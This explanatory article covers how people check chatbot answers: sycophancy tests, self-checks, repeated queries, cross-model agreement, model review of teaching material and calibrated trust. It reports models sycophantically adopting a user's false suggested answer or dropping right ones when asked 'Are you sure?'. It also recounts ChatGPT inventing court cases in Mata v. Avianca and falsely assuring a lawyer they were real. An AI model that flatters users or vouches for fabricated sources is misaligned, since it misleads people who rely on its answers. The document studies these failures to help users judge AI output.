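| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
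| Mistral-7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |

When asked "Are you sure?", the DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers, but it abandoned many more right ones because it had far more of them. Out of 1,000 solvable problems, it would get about 950 right at first. After the question, it would abandon about 410 of those and correct at most 35 of the 50 wrong ones.

GPT-4o had the opposite weakness. It almost never gave up a right answer, but it also repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. When it repeated an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong fell only from about 3% to a little over 2%.

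A change of answer was more informative with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed about 2% of its right answers and just over 40% of its wrong ones, so roughly 30% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with only 2% of all its initial answers. Most changes still replaced a right answer. The 30% estimate is rough because the model got only about 50 of the solvable problems wrong.

The question "Shouldn't it be 36?" is the clearest test of sycophancy because it gives the model a false answer to agree with. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the number, but the other four models did, mostly on problems without a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36 on 1,127 of those 2,600 problems. These problems contain too little information to contradict the user's number, and the same is often true of everyday questions. If the tenant doesn't name the city and then asks "Shouldn't it be 30?", the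 model has little information to check the suggestion against.

Models can also change their answers under pushback for reasons other than sycophancy. The DeepSeek model kept more of its right answers when the user proposed 36 (69.1%) than when the user only asked if it was sure (56.6%). If it had been trying to agree with the user, it should have abandoned more right answers after the suggestion than after the plain question. It may have treated any expression of doubt as a request to try something else.

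These results all come from short maths problems, and several of the models were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may behave differently. But the five models differed from one another, so a user can't learn from one chatbot how another will react to "Are you sure?"

### When a second pass finds the error

Asking a model to check its own answer is more likely to catch a slip in a calculation than an error that comes from a false rule the model has learned. The model may get the calculation right the second time, because it is able to do it, but it will probably apply the same false rule when it checks.

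In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-checks on two sets of multiple-choice questions that differ in roughly this way. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions that require reasoning and combining facts, while TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Five small open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered each question. Each model then judged whether its own answer was true or false, and Phalod used the probability the model gave to "True" to measure its confidence.

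Phalod scored this measure by how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance. For comparison, Phalod also scored the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer when writing it, which doesn't require a second pass.

| Model and questions | Without a self-check | With a self-check |
| --- | --- | --- |
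| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 56.2% | 36.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check helped the two Qwen models and Phi-2 a great deal. On TruthfulQA, the gains were small and two models did worse. TinyLlama's self-check tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones on TruthfulQA.

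The wording of the request also affected whether the self-check helped. The smaller Qwen model scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA without a self-check, 54.8% with the standard self-check wording, and 62.0% when asked to audit the answer.

The contrast fits the idea that self-checks catch slips better than misconceptions. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and Phalod warns against treating the comparison as proof of the cause. The models were also very small, and people using a chatbot don't see the probabilities. From a reply such as "Yes, that's correct", they can't tell whether the model gave "True" a probability of 55% or 99%.

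Many current models check their work while they reason, before the user sees an answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this helps. They collected the reasoning of four open models on four sets of competition-style maths problems and had GPT-5 classify each step. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the rest changed the approach.

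About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Even a perfect checker would confirm most steps if most were right, and correcting a single error can fix a whole solution, so the rechecks could still be useful. The researchers found better evidence that many were unnecessary by skipping some of them. Their program looked up how similar rechecks had turned out and prompted the model to move on if those had rarely found an error. This cut the text the models generated by up to 20.3% without making the answers less accurate.

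A reasoning model may therefore have checked its answer several times before the tenant types "Are you sure?" Any remaining errors are ones those checks missed, so another check of the same kind is less likely to catch them.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case of someone asking a model to confirm its own answer, two lawyers submitted invented court decisions in a lawsuit in 2023. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), written by the federal judge in New York who heard the case, gives the court's account.

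Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases to answer this, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to them. He used ChatGPT for the first time, believing it was "a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and then asked for cases that supported the argument. Castel wrote that ChatGPT made up the cases it gave him.

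Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases, and they filed it on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. On April 25, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of the supposed decisions cites itself as a precedent. Another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a lawsuit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

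Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. His May statement to the court suggested that these assurances had misled him before he filed the cases. In June, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel found that the conflicting accounts damaged his credibility. The court did not establish that Schwartz had trusted the chatbot's reassurance, although people often tell the story that way.

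No matter when Schwartz asked, ChatGPT's reply was worthless as evidence, because it had no legal database to consult and could easily have given the same assurance about a real case. Schwartz had also done a much better check by looking for the full *Varghese* decision. He couldn't find it, but he assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them and because they made false and misleading statements to the court.

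Courts now often deal with material invented by AI. The researcher Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions, which had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 entries, including 1,492 from the United States, as Vaquill (2026) reported. Penalties can go beyond a fine. On November 24, 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist.

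### Asking the same model again from scratch

If the tenant asks again in a new conversation and the answer is still 30 days, the model at least did not copy its first answer. But a model can give the same wrong answer many times.

Ding (2026, not the Ding who studied citations) measured how useful it is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* For a graduate course assignment, 53 people asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models difficult questions, repeating each one 50times and collecting 265,000 answers in total. Many of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

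The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those results, compared with 48% overall, so consistency was only a weak sign that its answer was right. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better when told to reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was consistent.

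Ding found a similar contrast among Claude models in a smaller test with 48 of the questions and 10 answers to each. Consistent answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for all its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent, but its consistent answers were right only 64% of the time, compared with 58% for all its answers.

Some of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of the 48 questions. The model also tended to avoid option D, whatever its content. A tenant who asks "Is it 30 or 60 days?" in two conversations could get a similar bias both times. It would be better to ask "How many days does the landlord have?" or at least to swap the numbers the second time.

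Ding chose very hard questions, and the official answers to some of them may be wrong. On easier questions, a repeated answer will more often be right because most answers are right. Repetition is still weak support for an answer, but it is worth noticing when the answer changes. If three new conversations give a tenant 30, 45 and 60 days, at least two of the answers are wrong, and the tenant has learned that the model is unreliable on this question.

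### Why two models can make the same mistake

Agreement between two separately trained models should be better evidence than one model repeating its answer, but how much better depends on whether they make different mistakes. Developers train their models on overlapping text and often use similar methods, so their models can make the same mistakes. If many websites give a 60-day limit without making clear that it applies to another state, two companies' models can both learn to answer "60 days".

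Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Better models make fewer errors overall, but checking one leading chatbot against another can miss the errors they share. Two models with different names may also be the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87%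 of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Ding compared gpt-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. For example, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Ding estimated that they would match by chance on about 38% of the 14, or between five and six. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, although a faulty answer key could explain some of those.

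Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as the errors overlap more. The first part of the formula is the overlap that would occur by chance.

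Suppose two models each judge 1,000 yes-or-no claims and each get 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 10 claims, and only 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of the models they tested. With that correlation, both models will be wrong on about 33 claims, and 3.8% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. That is about three times the rate with unrelated errors, but still well below the 10% error rate of one model alone.

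The researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, and the results were often worse than in this example. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Choosing a second model from a different family (a group of related models) helped only slightly. The researchers compared signals from inside the models instead of their written verdicts. Errors were less correlated between families, at 0.26 compared with 0.36 within a family. But in pairs from different families, both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the signals, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. For a user who wants a second opinion, the second model's accuracy therefore matters more than which company made it.

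Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Similarly, the tenant could ask "Is the limit 30 days?" in one conversation and "Is the limit 45 days?" in another. If the model says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. The method can't catch errors when a model consistently gives the wrong answer. It catches more errors when models tend to say yes, as many in the study did. That tendency is another reason to ask "How many days?" when trying to get the right answer.

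### When two models disagree

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, since at least one of them must be wrong (unless they answered different readings of the question). Often, one of them is also right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on 200 difficult questions from a range of subjects. The best model answered 85% correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 97% of the questions.

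It is hard to know which model to believe. Chen tested several programs that predict from the question which model will do best, and they achieved almost none of the possible gain from choosing the best model for each question. One of them, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths, chose the overall best model every time. A user who has read both answers has more information than these programs had, but someone who doesn't know the subject may pick the answer that sounds better.

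Some errors never cause a disagreement, however many models a user consults. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about twice as many as Chen had predicted from how often pairs of models made errors together. All the models were also wrong on the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options.

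A second chatbot is therefore most useful to the tenant for showing that an answer may be wrong. If one gives 30 days and the other 45, the tenant knows to read the housing code before writing to the landlord. Asking a third chatbot to break the tie would be less useful, since two of the three may have learned the same wrong rule.

### Whether a self-check is worth making

The main argument for self-checks is that they take almost no effort. Even in the illustration with the better model, where most flags were false alarms, looking up only the flagged answers would find 60% of the errors with about a ninth of the searches needed to look up every answer. People with hundreds of low-stakes answers to review can't look up every one, but they can use a self-check to decide which to look up first.

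Self-checks also work fairly well on problems whose steps can be tested. If the tenant moved out on June 17 and asks when a 30-day limit ends, the chatbot can recount the days, and the tenant can follow the count on a calendar. If the answer is a program, many chatbots can run it, which produces new evidence.

The argument against asking the same chatbot to check its answer is that the chatbot is the source of the error. The 30-day limit isn't calculated, so the chatbot has no step to redo. If it has learned the wrong rule and has no search or document to compare the answer with, its self-check will rely on that rule too. The tenant may also become more confident after a reply that would have been much the same if the answer were wrong.

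A model checking its own answer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the DeepSeek model did hundreds of times. Users can largely avoid this by treating a changed answer as a reason to look further, not as a correction. If the chatbot changes its answer from 30 days to 45 when asked "Are you sure?", the tenant has no good reason yet to prefer the second answer. A better follow-up is to ask what the answer depends on. The chatbot might reply that the limit varies by city, or that the deadline for the list of deductions differs from the deadline for returning the money, and the tenant can look up either point in the housing code.

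## Having a model review teaching material and check assumptions

If the tenant pastes the housing code into the conversation and asks the chatbot to check its answer against the code, the chatbot no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, and the tenant can read the same lines. Students and teachers make similar requests with textbook chapters, lecture notes and software documentation.

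Having a model review teaching material is a form of delegated review, in which a user asks a model to examine an answer or a document for errors and unstated assumptions. A student can check an answer against a chapter, but a teacher who asks a model to find mistakes in the chapter needs another standard. The model has to judge the chapter by what it learned in training, by a web search, or by whether the chapter contradicts itself.

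### Testing an answer against a text

A student could just ask "Does this chapter support the answer?", but a model may reply yes after finding one sentence that agrees. A more careful review has five steps:

1. The model lists everything that must be true for the answer to be right, including points the answer doesn't mention.
2. It finds the passage that bears on each assumption.
3. It quotes the passage and gives the page or section.
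4. It marks every assumption that the material, or the user's description of the problem, leaves open.
5. The user opens the passages and reads the text around them.

A model needs to see enough of the book to check its assumptions well. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that translated a logic textbook into a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents often missed assumptions that the textbook had introduced far from where it used them. In one case, an agent left out a condition at the very end of a long definition. A student should therefore give the model the whole chapter and any page of general conventions, and ask it to identify conditions that apply throughout.

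Users also have to read past the first words of the reply. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a tool that gives feedback on students' proofs, describes a student who rejected a correct message that treated a matrix's norm, a measure of its size, as undefined. The student searched "Can you take the norm of a non-square matrix?", saw an AI summary that began "Yes, you can", and stopped reading. After a later message raised more doubt, the student went back, read the rest of the same summary, and saw that it was about particular kinds of norm.

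### An example with 16 pupils

Suppose a teacher tests 16 pupils before and after a lesson, and their average score rises by 2 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 6 points on each test. The pupils' individual gains vary less, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The teacher asks a chatbot whether the rise could be due to chance. The chatbot uses an independent-samples t-test, which compares two separate groups. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance:

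t = 2 / √(6²/16 + 6²/16) = 2 / 2.12 ≈ 0.94.

If the average had not really changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about 35% of the time. The chatbot therefore tells the teacher there is no good evidence of improvement.

But the same pupils took both tests. Strong pupils tended to score well both times and weak pupils badly both times, so most of the 6-point spread comes from lasting differences between pupils. A paired test removes those differences by using each pupil's gain:

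t = 2 / (3/√16) = 2 / 0.75 ≈ 2.67.

Chance alone would produce a result like this only about 2% of the time. Both tests use the same 2-point gain, but the independent test compares it with far too much random variation. (If pupils' first scores had been unrelated to their second ones, the gains would have had a standard deviation of about 8.5, and both tests would have given 0.94.)

A textbook can help reveal a wrong choice of test. The teacher gives the chatbot OpenStax's chapter *Two Population Means with Unknown Standard Deviations*, which opens with the conditions for the independent test, and asks for the five-step review.

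| What the answer assumes | What the chapter contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two sets of scores are independent | A condition that the samples are independent and come from "two distinct populations" | Fails: the same pupils took both tests |
| The pupils are a random sample | A condition that both samples are simple random samples | Open: the teacher hasn't said how the class was formed |
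| The scores roughly follow a bell curve | A condition that this matters when samples are small | Open: the teacher has to look at the scores |
| A rise would show that the lesson worked | Nothing | Open: there was no class without the lesson |

The first row is enough to rule out the test. The teacher can find the right one in OpenIntro's *Inference for comparing paired means*, which lists exam scores before and after a course as an example of paired data. That test also has conditions, including large samples without extreme outliers. With only sixteen pupils, the teacher should check whether one or two unusual gains could account for the result.

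The review fails if the teacher never says that the same pupils took both tests. Suppose the teacher writes only that 16 scores averaged 50 and another 16 averaged 52, both with a standard deviation of 6. The chatbot may assume that the scores come from two classes, quote the correct sentence from OpenStax and mark the independence condition as met. The quotation would pass any citation check, but the conclusion would still be wrong, because no textbook records which pupils took the tests. A better review would mark independence as open and ask the teacher who took them. The teacher would also have to supply each pupil's gain, since the two averages and standard deviations are not enough to calculate the paired test.

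The textbook can also be a poor standard. A teacher who worries about the small sample might consider the Wilcoxon test, a common alternative for paired data. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) reviewed 25 textbooks and found that they disagree about what this test compares. Some describe it vaguely as "differences between groups", others as a test of the median, and others as a test of how the data are ordered. A model could correctly check an answer against one of these books and approve something that contradicts another, so it is worth taking a few extra minutes to check a second textbook.

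### How students check answers against what they have learned

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Cognition and Uncertainty Navigation with a Domain-Specific AI Chatbot*, interviewed 12 university students after a semester-long course on cloud computing. The students had used Cyberbot, a chatbot tailored to the course, mainly to check whether their approach to a task matched course expectations. They judged its answers by comparing them with lectures, course materials and what they already knew. When an answer was vague or conflicted with these, they looked elsewhere. They also consulted other students, instructors and documentation.

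Cyberbot's feedback mostly made students more confident in their existing plans or led to small changes. That may be because the plans were good, or because the chatbot tended to agree. The interviews don't show which, because the researchers did not measure whether Cyberbot's answers or the students' judgments were right. Agreement with the lectures is also weaker evidence than it seems when the chatbot was designed around the same course, though it does show that the answer fits the course, which may be all a student needs before an exam.

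A Duke University study, *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), did measure accuracy. Deutsch and Oca gave 38 engineering students four physics questions, each with a short solution by GPT-5.1, and asked them to decide without using AI whether each solution was right. The students had taken or were taking courses in the subject.

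| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

Students accepted wrong solutions in 7.9% of cases and rejected right ones in 21.1%. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people without medical training accepted about half of the wrong medical answers. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference. Asking the model again could not have replaced that knowledge as a check, because GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to each of these two questions in most of 100 attempts.

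The high rate of false rejections is less certain. Twelve of the sixteen came from one question, which may have been hard. The survey also asked students to look for errors, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be while doing homework.

Students who used AI more often tended to do worse at judging the solutions (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Frequent use may make people less careful, or students who find physics difficult may use AI more. The study had only four questions, so it can't show which explanation is right.

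A model can make mistakes in a review even when it has the correct answers. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model that had the correct answers to a statistics mock exam gave students feedback on their work. Two of the researchers read 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 7.0%. The error rate was about 11% when the student's answer was wrong, which is when students most need feedback, and 2.6% when it was right.

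### How teachers use models to review lessons

Teachers often use AI to prepare lessons, but how often they use it to review existing lessons is less clear. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), planning appeared in 63.8% of schoolteachers' requests to an AI platform. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) found that planning and explaining subject content were the most common topics in teachers' conversations with AI. Anthropic's *How educators use Claude* found that curriculum development was the most common use among university staff. These categories include both creating new lessons and changing old ones, so they don't show how many teachers asked the model to look for mistakes.

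Some teachers recommend using AI to review lessons rather than write them. Fitzyhistory's blog post *What Happens When You Invite AI to Audit Your Lessons* argues that experienced teachers gain more when AI analyses lessons they already have. They otherwise rarely get detailed feedback, perhaps from one administrator visit a year. Berry's *A pair of ears in every lesson?* discusses giving trainee teachers feedback based on transcripts of their lessons. This feedback covers what happened in the classroom as well as what the trainee had planned.

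The wording of the request matters here too. Education Week (2025) reports that two education researchers, Trust and Maloy, suggest teachers give a chatbot their lesson plan on Shays' Rebellion, an uprising in Massachusetts in the 1780s, and ask for 15 ways to improve it. This is a good way to get ideas but a poor test of the lesson, because a good plan and a bad one will both get 15 suggestions. To find errors, a teacher should ask separately for factual mistakes and say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

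Teachers also have to review what models write for them. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a lesson on a decision-making framework. The model illustrated the framework with a choice of where to buy a drink, but misapplied it. The educator caught the mistake before any student saw it. The framework first appeared in the course, so the model could not have learned it in training, and only someone who knew the course material could have judged the example.

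### False alarms

A review can fail by flagging something that is correct or by missing an error. False alarms are easier to count than missed errors because an expert can check every flag.

In *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues (2026) had AI agents flag possible mistakes in a 283-page Romanian school textbook on computer science. Another model then filtered out the flags that seemed to be false alarms. An expert judged the 56 remaining flags and found 35 correct, 13 debatable and 8 wrong. One real error was a search program that reported finding a value whether or not it was there.

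All 18 flags about programming syntax were correct. Of the 18 about contradictions, 8 were clearly correct, 5 were debatable and 5 were wrong. Some false alarms in the system's unfiltered output came from the subject's normal conventions, such as counting from 1 in Pascal, and others came from characters that the software had garbled when reading the PDF. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a flag was correct. It averaged 0.62 for correct flags and 0.43 for wrong ones, with a lot of overlap between the two groups.

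Models can also find errors in text that many people have read. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes a month-long test that began on October 5, 2025. Each day, Bayer, an experienced editor, asked ChatGPT 5 to "find at least one error" in that day's featured article on Wikipedia's main page. Bayer checked every reported error and confirmed at least one in 28 of the 31 articles. An article on a skyscraper gave 70 floors in its fact box and 67 in its introduction, apparently because of vandalism in 2020. Another article converted 5 miles to 10 kilometres.

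Other flags were wrong. ChatGPT claimed that an article about one video game did not support a sales figure for another, but the article mentioned that figure in passing. It also reported that a price was missing, but the price displayed correctly on Bayer's screen. Bayer often had to spend considerable time learning about a subject to judge a flag, and a user without that time or experience may not do so.

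Bayer's prompt implied that each article contained an error, but that did little harm here, because nearly every one did.

### Missed errors

Researchers can count missed errors only if they know all the errors in a document, so they usually plant some and see how many the model finds. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker that has GPT-5 look for mistakes in AI research papers and then review its own list. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used models to insert into each paper an error that undermined one of its main claims. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on manuscripts with 145 errors.

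| Test | Model | Planted errors | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5, two passes | 90 in 15 altered papers | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 713, one per altered paper | 39.1% within ten guesses |
| Xi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same 713 | 21.5% within ten guesses |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | Pixtral-Large | 145 | 14–18%, or 25% when asked to verify |

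Bianchi and colleagues also measured false alarms. They checked 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), though they had chosen only papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake. If both of their rates held for a chapter with ten errors, the checker would find six, add about one false alarm and miss four, so, as with a self-check, material without a flag isn't necessarily correct.

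How often a model finds an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In the manuscripts, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and 20% to 36% of the contradictions between numbers. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, in which the text describes a rise as a fall or a fall as a rise. Deutsch and Oca's paper contains a similar mistake. It describes students as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the percentages in the same sentence show the opposite.

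Asking a model directly for errors helps. Pixtral-Large found more errors when the prompt told it to verify the manuscript. Xi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 did better when asked for errors than when asked for a general review.

Models also have trouble judging how serious an error is. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that they tend to confuse important mathematical errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. In Bianchi and colleagues' test, the researchers and the checker also disagreed about seriousness. The researchers rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those that way.

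Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, and *K2-Horizon* warns that they can be unlike anything a person would write. But results were similar on news text when Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, modelled their test errors on newspaper corrections. GPT-5.4 scored 52% at identifying the incorrect words, measured by F1, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms.

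The strongest current models are probably better than these figures suggest. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After the researchers had reviewed their translations, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found errors in 11 of them. In seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would probably have supplied them without noticing, but a student might not.

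One pass may still miss errors. In *Representations of p-adic reductive groups*, Renard (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro proofread the author's own mathematics book after readers had already contributed many corrections. Gemini produced a long list of typos, and a second, more systematic review with Claude found more typos and some mathematical errors.

### Assumption harvesting

The check on the pupils' scores failed when the teacher left out a fact that the chatbot needed. A teaching proposal called assumption harvesting addresses this problem by having users compare an answer's assumptions with their own situation. Cheng (2026), in *Assumption Harvesting*, taught it in a seven-hour workshop to eight students and early-career professionals in Taipei. It has four steps:

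1. Audit: the user asks the model what assumptions its answer relies on.
2. Scan: the user decides which of them don't fit.
3. Clarify: the user asks the model to explain any that are unclear.
4. Resolve: the user corrects the assumptions that matter most and has the model work through the problem again.

In the pupils example, the audit might produce the line "The two sets of scores come from different pupils". The teacher would know at once that this is false, without knowing anything about t-tests.

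The list of assumptions, like a source requested afterwards, may not show what shaped the answer, but the teacher can still judge each assumption directly. The greater risk is that the list is incomplete. *HiddenLens* (2026), a system for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements, reached an F1 score of 79%, which is consistent with many omissions and false alarms.

Before the workshop, Cheng interviewed the participants and had a model write a proposal and then list its assumptions. Participants could often pick out the fragile ones, such as assumptions about the audience or the budget, but none described systematically looking for assumptions when they used AI themselves.

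Cheng did not measure whether participants learned anything. Some wrote afterwards that they read AI answers more sceptically, but these comments were voluntary, there was no comparison group, and Cheng both taught the workshop and evaluated it. Cheng presents the results only as evidence that the workshop is feasible.

### Who should make the list first

One objection to delegating this work is that people who always ask a model for the assumptions get no practice at finding them. MIT's *reading matters* (2026), a set of course notes on reading research with AI, cites the generation effect, a 1978 finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they receive it. The notes also cite a 2024 experiment in an introductory programming course, in which students with an AI assistant stopped looking things up elsewhere and learned no more than students without one.

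A ready-made list can also narrow what people check, as U-Lens's marks on doubtful statements did for some readers. A teacher who works only through the chatbot's list may never think about something missing from it, such as whether the second test was easier than the first.

One reply is that most people don't list assumptions themselves anyway. Cheng's participants used AI often and still did not look for assumptions until they saw some. A model's list added a step they had been skipping, and they could judge the assumptions once they saw them. The list could also teach them what to look for next time, but this is a guess, because nobody tested whether they later made lists of their own.

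Much of the conflict disappears if the user writes a list first. The MIT notes recommend something similar for research papers, where students explain their own understanding to the model and let it correct them. The teacher could write "same pupils, same difficulty, one class" before asking the chatbot for its list. The teacher can then check the chatbot's list for anything they may have overlooked, and pass on any facts it may need that appear only on their own.

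Groups can practise this by having Claude write a document on a familiar topic and then looking for gaps and unchecked assumptions together, as Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests. Knowing the topic lets them judge whether what they find is really a problem.

Either list can grow long, and most assumptions don't matter. The MIT notes have a rule for checking AI summaries that also works here. Under that rule, a missing detail matters only if restoring it would change what the reader concludes or does. For example, the teacher's conclusion depends on whether the same pupils took both tests, but probably not on whether they took them in the same room.

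## Whether these strategies amount to calibrated trust

Calibrated trust requires people to be more doubtful about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A tenant who asks for sources, consults a second chatbot and reads the housing code clearly doesn't believe everything a chatbot produces, but may still trust the wrong answers.

### What calibrated trust requires

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They defined calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators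 showed distrust by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of questions. Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability (resolution) and whether it is tied to particular functions and moments (specificity). Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot four everyday questions for every one about local rules, and the chatbot gets 98% of the everyday questions right but only 58% of those about local rules. It is then right 90% of the time. If the tenant is 90% confident in every answer, that confidence matches the average but is far too high for answers about local rules. It also doesn't help the tenant decide which answers to look up.

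Each answer the tenant receives ends up in one of four cells:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant accepts it | Justified reliance | Overreliance |
| The tenant rejects it | Underreliance | Justified rejection |

A tenant who believes every answer without checking treats right and wrong answers the same, and so does one who rejects every answer. All the answers go in the top row in the first case and in the bottom row in the second.

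Checking every answer is a less obvious failure of calibrated trust, because a good check will lead people to accept most right answers and reject most wrong ones. The tenant was equally suspicious of every answer beforehand, so only the check separated the right answers from the wrong ones. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten lookups would only confirm a right answer.

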